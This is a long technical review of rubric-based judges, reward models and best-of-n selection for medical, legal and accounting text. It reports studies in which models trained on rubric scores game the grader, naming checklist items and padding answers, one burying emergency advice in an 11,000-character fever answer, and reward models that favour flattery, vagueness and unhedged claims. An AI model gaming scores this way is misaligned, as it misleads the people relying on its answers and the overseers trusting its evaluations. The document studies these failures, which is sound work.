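The best-known rubric benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. It has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 marks each criterion in a separate request. Researchers still use that judge with its original prompt. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews. Recent evaluations of leading models on HealthBench also penalise longer answers, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

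PRBench has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Similar benchmarks exist for science and consulting. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite GDPval, OpenAI's collection of economically valuable work tasks, as an example of grading AI agents' work with rubrics.

HealthBench and PRBench both report how well judge models agree with experts, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy at recognising met and unmet criteria. A perfect score is 1.

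| Benchmark | Judge model | Judge's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| HealthBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| PRBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| PRBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

A good judge model agrees with an expert about as often as another expert would. This still leaves many errors, and even small ones matter when drafts are close in quality. Suppose a rubric has 16 equally weighted criteria, a judge marks each one correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. If two memos are identical except that one meets an extra criterion, the judge scores the better memo higher about 68% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

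### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on a judge's mistakes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. As a check, three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, graded the same answers.

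Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The stronger judge greatly reduced the problem, but a substantial share of the new credit was probably still undeserved.

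The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related point or a general discussion of the topic. For instance, a judge might accept "appeals are subject to a time limit" when the lawyer's criterion requires the date. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training, so the same kinds of mistakes would probably affect a best-of-n filter.

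### High scores for worse answers

Even when a judge marks answers against a rubric accurately, a higher score doesn't guarantee a better answer. The three checking models compared medical answers from a model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.02 points lower in overall quality. They were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

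Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or the absence of a fault. In HealthBench, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once.

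*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests whether the weighted sum itself causes the problem. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. On HealthBench, the smaller model's score on criteria written for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

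To compare fields, the researchers also scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria: whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the person asking, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. They call the average of the four scores "appropriateness". The table gives the results, along with those of an experiment on the training score that they ran before any training.

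| Field | Appropriateness before training | Change after training on summed criteria | Effect on score of naming an item | Effect on score of adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

For the last two columns, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each field. In one version they named a checklist item without analysing it, and in another they added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. Naming an item raised scores most in medicine, where many criteria only require a mention. Deleting the main recommendation from a medical answer lowered its score by just 0.9 points, no more than rewording the answer did. A medical answer could therefore omit its main recommendation,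 name one more checklist item and score higher.

Science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming an item did not change the score in 195 of 300 cases. Adding unrequested material still raised scores, and the trained model's science answers became more complete but less focused. In medicine, the trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The judge found that the answer met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which requires that advice to seek emergency care not be buried in a long answer.

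Unrequested material also raised scores in writing, but appropriateness still improved there, so a score that rewards extra material doesn't always make text worse. The paper doesn't establish why, but suggests that the trained model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

The harm is clearest in medicine. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric chose the untrained model in 66% and 94% of decided medical comparisons. In science, one judge almost always chose the trained model, while the other chose the untrained one 90% of the time. In dialogue, both judges chose the trained model in most comparisons. The lower appropriateness scores in science and dialogue may therefore be partly due to scoring that is stricter about length than some readers would be.

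### Repairing the rubric

The proposed fix, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if a draft meets all of them. For each prompt, a model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and adds a failure clause to each, describing a fault that removes all credit for that group. In one example, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups covering the need for urgent care, possible causes, tests and clear communication. An answer that treats the situation as non-urgent gets no credit for the urgent-care group, whatever else it contains.

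The lawyer could put the deadline, the conclusion and the ban on promising success into one group worth 26 points, and the other four criteria into another worth 16. Memo A would then score 26 out of 42, or 62%, and Memo B would score 38%. A failure clause could also take away the second group's points if the memo mentions a reasonable excuse without applying it to the client's facts. This would reduce Memo B's score to zero.

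In medicine, ProRubric raised the smaller model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering its rubric score. That recovers more than a third of the loss but is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit from different groups still adds up, so extra material still raises the total. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

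In medicine, a simpler change worked about as well as ProRubric. When the judge read the whole original checklist and gave one mark out of ten, the trained model scored 36.7. Cutting the answers' length by 42%, while still scoring each criterion separately and adding up the marks, brought the score only to 27.1. In science, the single mark helped much less than ProRubric. A single mark would be the easiest change to test for a firm that already has a checklist.

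Strict grouping can leave a filter with too many ties. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same score in about two thirds of the batches, so a best-of-8 filter would have to choose among them at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that marking each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight settings they tested, but didn't consistently make the judgements more accurate.

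A rubric may also lack a necessary criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives full marks to an answer naming Paris as the capital of France, even if the answer also places Paris in Asia. The paper's method has a model write bad answers that would get full marks, then revises the rubric to catch them. On nine sets of answer pairs, the resulting rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written by a model when asked directly. The pairs cover subjects such as mathematics, code and chat, but a lawyer could use the same approach by trying to write a bad memo that earns full marks.

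### Whether best-of-n has the same problem

The incentive to name items and add material should carry over to best-of-n, because the researchers measured it on an untrained model's answers and a filter would use the same score. Among the lawyer's eight memos, one that briefly mentions everything on the list has an advantage over one that analyses the main issue well.

Filtering a few drafts would probably cause a smaller decline than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning made medical answers almost four times as long, while best-of-8 can make any kind of draft at most eight times as common. With a strong KL divergence penalty, the trained model also scored 49.3 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, though its rubric score improved much less. This evidence is only indirect because reinforcement learning and filtering change text in different ways.

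*Scoring Higher* also tested selected text by fine-tuning the smaller model on a public collection of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3, so selecting by rubric doesn't necessarily cause the collapse seen with reinforcement learning. However, the experiment had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen answers, so the improvement may have come from the quality of the collection as a whole.

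Few studies have directly tested best-of-n with rubric scores. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved answers to medical and scientific questions, but they also measured the improvement with rubric scores, so an answer chosen because it named more rubric items would also score higher on that measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics as a way to choose among candidates, but its examples come mainly from programming and tool use.

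A combined score looks promising for small batches of answers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) average a rubric score with a mark for the whole answer, and add program checks for requirements such as length. On RewardBench 2, which mostly uses sets of four answers, this method raised one judge model's result from 66.3% to 78.1% and a stronger one's from 80.0% to 85.1%. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so some of the gain may reflect its knowledge. The benchmark contains no letters or legal memos.

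A firm could test the method on its own documents by generating 16 drafts for each of a few dozen requests, then selecting one by rubric and another at random. Lawyers would compare the two without seeing the scores and record any serious omissions. Repeating the comparison with 4 and 64 drafts would show whether selecting from more drafts helps or harms quality. The lawyers should judge each draft as a whole, because marking it against the same rubric could hide the faults the test is meant to find.

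## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

The simplest way to keep a filter from choosing overrated letters is to compare fewer drafts. Other rules use a large batch but give the top score less influence, for example by choosing the draft partly at random or by combining several reward models. Each rule has at least one setting, and choosing it well requires judgements of true quality, which the reward model can't provide.

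### Choosing the number of drafts

A firm can find a good n from a fairly small set of expert ratings. Suppose it takes 50 requests not used to train the reward model, generates 16 letters for each, and has accountants rate all 800 without seeing the reward model's scores. These ratings cover every n from 1 to 16, because a smaller batch can be treated as a random subset of the 16. When n is 4, the letter with the highest score is selected in 25% of subsets, the second in 20% and the third in about 16%. Averaging the ratings with these weights gives the expected quality of best-of-4, and another set of weights gives best-of-8.

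The estimate for 16 drafts is based on 50 ratings, one per request. If those ratings have a standard deviation of one, the standard error is about 0.14, which may well exceed the difference between 8 drafts and 16. Since quality changes little near its peak, the firm can choose the smallest n that does about as well as the best.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak by solving an equation. It needs a set of texts with both proxy scores and true-quality scores, but no access to the generator. It first converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n weights rank u by nu^(n−1), so if q(u) is the average true quality at that rank, quality stops rising when

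∫ q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n log u is positive near the top of the ranking and negative lower down, because an extra draft shifts weight upwards. The equation holds when this shift no longer improves the average.

If the score ranks letters perfectly except in its top 5%, as in the earlier example, the letter selected from n drafts has an average quality of 19(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/(n + 1). This peaks at 0.72 with six drafts, so HedgeTune would return n = 6. If only the top 1% were wrong, the best n would be 14.

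The equation also holds at a low point in quality. If quality falls at first and then recovers with more drafts, the equation's only solution is the worst n, so it is safer to plot quality at every n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a larger reward model to supply the true-quality scores. That makes calibration cheap, but any mistake this judge shares with the proxy will go unnoticed.

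The same researchers propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with the number of drafts set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When scores are evenly spread, as ranks are, the output closely follows the optimal, exponentially tilted distribution. At the same average score, the divergences of the two distributions differ by at most 0.007 nats.

The practical gain is small because best-of-n on ranks is already close to the optimum. With μ = 7, or eight drafts on average, the selected letter outscores an unselected one 87.8% of the time, at a divergence of 1.10 nats. The formulas for best-of-n give 87.6% at that divergence. The main advantage is finer control, since μ can be any positive number while n must be a whole number.

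### Drawing the winner at random

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes drawing one of the n drafts at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), instead of always choosing the one with the top score. A small λ makes the top-scoring draft almost certain to be chosen, and a very large λ makes all drafts about equally likely.

At λ = 0.5, the accountant's four highest-scoring letters have weights of 44.7, 16.4, 11.0 and 6.0. These add up to about 78, so the first letter's chance of being selected is 44.7/78, or 57%.

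| Letter's score | Best-of-4 | Soft, λ = 0.5 | Soft, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 100% | 57% | 32% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Average score sent | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.42 |

If the letter that scored 1.4 is the only one that gives the appeal deadline, soft selection selects it about a quarter of the time or slightly less, whereas best-of-4 never does. The average score at λ = 2 is close to the 1.35 expected from a purely random choice, so this setting hardly uses the reward model.

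Soft selection takes no more compute than best-of-n with the same number of drafts. As n grows with λ fixed, its output approaches the tilted distribution, so a larger batch doesn't keep strengthening the preference for high scores. The paper proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats with this bound takes 14 drafts at λ = 0.5 but about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

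Outliers are a problem when the rule uses raw scores. If a fault adds 100 points to one letter's score, that letter's weight at λ = 0.5 rises by a factor of e²⁰⁰, and the rule is as certain to select it as best-of-n would be. Converting scores to ranks first, as HedgeTune does, avoids this.

Khalaf and colleagues measured the gain on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as true quality and built a proxy that agreed with them except in the top 5%, where it reversed the order. With about 50 or more drafts, soft selection with the best λ gave 10% higher quality than best-of-n. But the comparison used the same number of drafts for both rules, and best-of-n with fewer drafts would also have avoided much of the decline in quality.

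### Combining or capping scores

An ensemble scores each draft with several reward models, on the theory that their scores will differ when one of them overrates a draft. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores. Suppose three models give letter A scores of 2.4, 2.2 and 0.5, and letter B scores of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. A ranks higher by the mean, 1.7 to 1.5, but B ranks higher by the minimum, 1.4 to 0.5. B also ranks higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 1.50 to 1.34.

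Coste and colleagues found that using the ensemble's minimum score or the variance penalty nearly eliminated the decline in quality at large n. Their reward models were very small, and they used another model's scores as the measure of true quality. An ensemble of five reward models needs five training runs and five times as much scoring, but no extra drafts.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) objected in *Helping or Herding?* that models trained alike share errors, which comparing the models cannot reveal. If true quality and each model's error both have a variance of one, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 drafts with a single model then raises quality by an average of 1.25 standard deviations. Averaging five models with independent errors would increase this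 gain to 1.61. With a correlation of 0.5, five models would reach 1.40, and even an unlimited number would reach only 1.44.

Capping the score takes less work. Every score above a fixed mark counts as equal to it, and the software breaks ties at random. In the earlier example, the score was exact except for a fault that gave one letter in 1,000 a huge bonus, and best-of-n gained almost nothing at 5,000 drafts. If the cap is set where the top 5% of letters begin, a faulty letter can only tie with them, and the average gain stays at about two standard deviations however many drafts there are.

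The same cap fails if the reward model misranks the whole top 5%. With many drafts, the filter picks at random from the letters it misjudges, and in the earlier example their average quality is no higher than that of an unselected letter. A cap protects against rare, extreme scores only if it is set below the point where the score stops predicting quality.

Selection can also use pairwise verdicts without turning them into scores, which matters when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose readers prefer letter A to letter B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle. A Nash-based rule instead chooses at random among the letters, with probabilities set so that no single letter beats the rule's choice more than half the time. In this example, it sends A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. Comparing every pair among eight drafts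 takes 28 comparisons. The rule handles inconsistent preferences well, but if the judge is biased towards confident letters, the rule's choices will be too.

### Limiting how common a draft can become

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each draft a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if the score is below c. The user sets β, and the software finds the cutoff c that makes the weights average one. For the accountant's eight letters with β at 0.5, c is 0.42. The top five letters then have a 37%, 24.5%, 19.5%, 12% and 7% chance of being selected, and the other three have none. With β at 0.1, only the top two can be selected, with chances of 81% and 19%.

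These weights maximise the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence. The divergence is half the average of (multiplier − 1)², where a text's multiplier is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. It penalises large multipliers much more heavily than KL divergence does. Making a one-in-a-thousand kind of letter 100 times as common adds about 0.46 to the KL divergence and 4.9 to the chi-squared divergence. An unusual letter with a suspiciously high score therefore can't dominate the output.

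To draw a letter, the software calculates c from a batch, then goes through the drafts and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The number of drafts needed grows roughly in proportion to the maximum score divided by β. Drawing from the exponentially tilted distribution in the same way can take a number of drafts that grows exponentially with that ratio. At a ratio of 10, the first method needs tens of drafts, while the second can need more than 20,000.

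Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and science questions, using several small generators and four reward models. When Mistral-7B answered school mathematics problems and the weakest reward model scored the answers, the new rule raised accuracy by 4% relative to an unselected answer, while best-of-n lowered it by 12%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the new rule by 53%. However, these comparisons used the best β for the new rule but kept n fixed at 8,192 drafts for best-of-n. The researchers report that the two perform similarly when n is also tuned. A small test on open-ended chat requests was too noisy to show which was better.

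Sriraman and Block propose a simpler variant, which draws N drafts, keeps the top N/M by score and picks one of those at random. With 64 drafts and M set to 8, it picks from the top eight. No letter can become more than eight times as common as it would be without selection, which is also the limit for best-of-8. The selected letter outscores one generated without selection 93% of the time, compared with 89% for best-of-8. This improvement requires eight times as many drafts but does not raise the limit.

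As N grows, this becomes a threshold filter that accepts the top 1/M of drafts for each prompt. Setting the threshold separately for each prompt keeps the filter from removing whole kinds of letter. Sriraman and Block give proofs but no experiments.

The table compares the rules on the score that is wrong in its top 5%, with each rule at its best setting. A firm could find that setting only from expert ratings. Without selection, letters have an average quality of 0.48.

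| Rule, applied to ranks | Best setting | Drafts | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 0.14 | very many | 0.70 |
| Chi-squared rule | β = 0.07 | very many | 0.75 |
| Random pick from the top | top 14 | 64 | 0.77 |
| Always the sixth-highest | none | 64 | 0.89 |

The last rule does best because it avoids the misjudged letters almost every time, not because of randomness. But nobody would choose it without knowing exactly where the score fails. The other rules improve on best-of-n by at most 0.05 and need far more drafts, so they offer only a modest gain to a firm that can tune n.

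*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* examines another way to stay close to typical text, which is to lower the generator's temperature as well as tilting towards high scores. A letter's probability is then proportional to p^(1/T) × exp(score/β), where p is its original probability and T is the temperature. At T = 0.5, a letter that was ten times rarer than another becomes 100 times rarer before the scores are applied. For long texts, this effect can outweigh the score. A difference of 0.1 nats per token between two 300-token letters adds up to 30 nats, or a ratio of about ten trillion to one.

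### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues, including Block, conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal, while Sriraman and Block conclude that it is optimal if n is tuned. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the reward model and different measures of success.

The 2025 paper assumes that the average squared difference between score and true quality is at most ε² on the generator's ordinary drafts. Best-of-n makes any given draft at most n times as common, so the average squared error among selected drafts is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the average error for the selected letter could be as high as 0.4 with 16 drafts and 0.8 with 64.

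Using fewer drafts reduces this risk but makes it less likely that the batch includes an excellent letter. The shortfall is how far the expected true quality of the selected letter falls below what a better writer would achieve. With the best choice of n, best-of-n has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, where ε is the reward model's error. The chi-squared rule has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would make the guaranteed shortfall 1,000 times smaller for the chi-squared rule, but only 100 times smaller for best-of-n. Once β is fixed, the chi-squared rule's guarantee also doesn't get worse as the batch grows.

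Best-of-n does nearly as well when no text is vastly more likely to come from the better writer than from the generator. This is the case for questions with right and wrong answers, where any correct answer is ideal. Huang and colleagues think this explains why the two rules differed so little in their mathematics tests. They expect a larger gap where quality comes in degrees, as it does in professional text, but they haven't tested this.

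In their 2026 paper, Sriraman and Block assume only that the score and true quality seldom disagree about which of two ordinary drafts is better. They measure success by the win rate against an unselected draft. If the score and true quality disagree on a share ε of pairs, best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is at most roughly nε, plus a term for good letters too rare to appear in n drafts. Sriraman and Block prove that no other rule can do much better in the worst case. They also construct cases where the chi-squared rule's shortfall is larger than their own variant's by an arbitrarily large factor.

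They argue that win rate is the natural measure because developers train and evaluate reward models using comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which draft best-of-n selects. This is a good argument for preferring their assumption as a description of how reward models work, but it doesn't establish what a client needs from a letter.

Neither guarantee is very informative for the reward models now available for prose. In the test with professional writers, the experts preferred the text that the reward model scored higher only 66% of the time. If the rest are counted as errors, ε is 0.34 and nε exceeds one at three drafts. A win rate can't fall short by more than one, so the guarantee rules nothing out for three or more drafts. Some of that disagreement is between experts, but even with an error rate of 10%, nothing is guaranteed at ten drafts. The guarantee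 also weakens when the comparison text comes from elsewhere, such as from a partner at the firm. "Optimal" here means that no other rule has a much better worst case, but the worst case may still be very bad.

### Small wins and grave errors

Suppose a reward model ranks letters perfectly, except that one letter in 100 gives the wrong appeal deadline in a confident tone, and the model ranks these letters above all others. The model misjudges only about 2% of pairs, but about 15% of batches of 16 contain at least one such letter, and the filter selects one whenever they do.

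The selected letter is still better than an unselected one about 80% of the time. But if a missed deadline costs the client $10,000, the expected cost per letter has risen from $100 to almost $1,500, and better wording in the other letters is unlikely to make up for that. This loss shows up in expected quality but not in win rate.

Squared error would also have given a warning, because misjudging one letter in 100 by $10,000 gives a root-mean-square error of $1,000. Huang and colleagues' approach therefore suits professional text better when errors can be serious. But a reward model trained on comparisons has no dollar scale, so a firm using this approach would have to estimate the cost of serious errors separately.

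A different selection rule wouldn't solve this. Sriraman and Block prove that if quality has no fixed limits, then for any rule there are cases where an arbitrarily small pairwise error comes with an arbitrarily large loss of expected quality. A limit on multipliers helps somewhat, but even a limit of four allows a fourfold increase in wrong deadlines. A firm would do better to check the deadline in every draft and discard the drafts that get it wrong before comparing scores.

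### Preferences that remain in the score

All the rules that work from a single score also cannot distinguish quality from other features that raise the score. Suppose the score equals a letter's quality plus half its length, where both are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. On average, best-of-16 then raises quality by 1.58 and length by 0.79, while best-of-4 raises them by 0.92 and 0.46. Soft selection, a cap or the chi-squared rule would change both figures in the same proportion, because each rule depends only on the score, and at every score the expected increase in length is half the expected increase in quality.

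An ensemble of reward models doesn't help if all its members learned to favour length from the same comparisons. They give a long letter similarly high scores, so the variance penalty doesn't lower its ranking. A rule that selects less strongly for the score shortens the letters only at the expense of quality, and changing that trade-off requires a different score.

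## What selection changes besides quality

Suppose a reward model slightly prefers letters that open with sympathy. The letters the accountant sends will score higher on average, and more of them will open with sympathy. Each letter will look normal, so nobody could detect the change from a single letter. The software has also deleted the rejected drafts, so nobody can compare the letters sent with what the generator usually writes. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of the change either.

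Selection changes a feature's frequency most when that feature alone decides which drafts score higher. If 20% of drafts open with sympathy and always outscore the rest, best-of-8 sends a letter without a sympathetic opening only when none of the eight drafts has one. The chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so 83% of the letters sent open with sympathy. The same calculation applies to features that lower the score. If 80% of drafts admit some doubt about the appeal and always score lower than drafts that don't, only 17% of the letters sent will admit any doubt.

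Few real features guarantee a higher score. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution and that a sympathetic opening adds half a standard deviation. A draft with a sympathetic opening then outscores one without it 64% of the time. The table shows how often the feature appears in the selected letters under each assumption.

| Drafts (n) | Feature always wins | Feature wins 64% of pairs |
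|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% |
| 8 | 83% | 33% |
| 16 | 97% | 37% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 44% |

If a reward model gives the higher score to the draft with a particular feature in 64% of pairs, it still favors the other draft in more than a third of them, so someone looking at a few examples could easily miss the preference. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 drafts still more than doubles how often the feature appears.

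### Two ways to detect a change

One way is to score matched pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in a single feature. The accountant's firm could take 100 letters, write each with and without a sympathetic opening, and see which version scores higher. But rewriting a letter usually changes other things too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite each text twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. They also asked people to judge the same pairs, because a feature that changes the reward model's score may also matter to readers, which would justify the change.

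The other way is to count how often the feature appears among all the candidates, among the selected ones, and among candidates picked at random, one per prompt. This requires the firm to keep its rejected drafts. The share among all candidates is what random picking would produce on average, and the random picks show how much a sample of that size varies by chance. If a program can't recognise the feature, human readers can look for it in the selected texts and use the random picks as a fair comparison. With 200 prompts, a share of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a rise to 23% could easily be chance, but a rise to 33% would be unmistakable.

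Matched pairs measure a bias in the reward model's score, while counting measures a change in the selected text, so the two methods can give different answers. A reward model may score lists much higher in matched pairs, but selection won't make lists more common if the generator already writes one every time. Selected letters may also be longer than random ones even if length doesn't affect the score, because the model favors letters that give the appeal deadline and those happen to be longer. Most of the published evidence comes from matched pairs.

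### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features that are common in machine-written text: length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature they used 100 questions, each with two answers, one showing more of the feature than the other. Three people judged every pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three general language models acting as judges.

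The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Whether such preferences are a problem depends on how they compare with people's. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about one pair in eight. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs. Part of this disagreement may come from the counting method, which treated a pair that people considered equal as a preference against the feature, while a reward model almost never gives two texts the same score.

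Vagueness is probably the most serious of these biases for professional text. The vague answers made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A vague letter might mention "important deadlines" and "several options" without giving a date or naming an option. Every sentence would be true, so a quick check for errors would find nothing wrong. The researchers tested vagueness with questions about language-processing research, where readers want specifics, and a client who needs to know when to appeal wants them just as much.

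The reward models' preferences probably came partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have amplified these modest imbalances. On the matched pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model and −0.12 with being chosen by people.

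Some reward models favor long answers, and others favor short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often with and without padding. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but often chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models chose short wrong answers over long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

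A firm therefore can't assume that its filter favours long letters just because older reward models did. A newer model might reject the only letter that explains the appeal procedure in full.

### Flattery and agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for flattery with questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the general language models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A firm that replaces its reward model with a general chatbot as judge could therefore end up with more flattering letters.

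Despite the similar rates, the reward models differed from the majority on about 41% of the flattery pairs, so they often rewarded flattery where people disliked it and penalised it where people didn't mind.

Agreeing with a user's mistake is a more harmful kind of flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. Five reward models preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader, the figure was 31%. When the user suggested the right answer, the models preferred the response that agreed in 60% to almost 100% of cases.

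Instructions for professional documents often contain this kind of suggestion. A client may write that she assumes her illness will cancel the penalty, and the accountant may paste her message into the prompt. If seven drafts correct her and one agrees, a filter with this bias may select the one that agrees.

### Hedging in clinical and legal opinions

The bias against hedging goes back at least to the early open reward models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the OpenAssistant reward model to score different ways of beginning an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. The gap was large even though the human comparisons behind the model showed only a slight dislike of hedges, which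 appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A sensible ranking would put a plain correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models they tested instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

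In a clinical or legal opinion, the hedge is often part of the answer. A patient who reads that her rash is "probably an allergy, though early shingles is possible" knows to come back if it blisters, but she may not know this if she reads only "the rash is an allergy". If both versions are among the candidates, a filter with this bias tends to select the second, even when the doctor's notes support the first. The accountant's letter has the same problem, because "you will probably lose" and "you will lose" could lead the client to different decisions about a large penalty.

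Readers are unlikely to notice that a hedge is missing. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A filter that removes hedges can therefore make readers more confident even if it doesn't favor words like "certain".

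These experiments used short factual questions, and a professional would not begin a written opinion with "I'm not entirely sure". Professional hedges usually come with a reason, such as a missing test result or two conflicting court decisions, and a reward model may penalise them less. But a lawyer who qualifies every sentence gives the client nothing to act on, so the filter should favour text whose confidence matches the strength of the evidence.

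Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The correlation between the label it preferred and whether it could answer the question correctly ranged from zero to 0.35, so the confidence a filter selects may reveal little about whether the answer is right.

Hedges are among the easiest features to count. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compiled 105 hedging expressions and 76 confident ones from models' answers, and their pattern-matching program identified these expressions with more than 90% accuracy. A firm would need to add phrases from its own profession, such as "cannot exclude" in a radiology report or "on balance" in a legal opinion.

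### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what others call standard American English. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, into African American Language.

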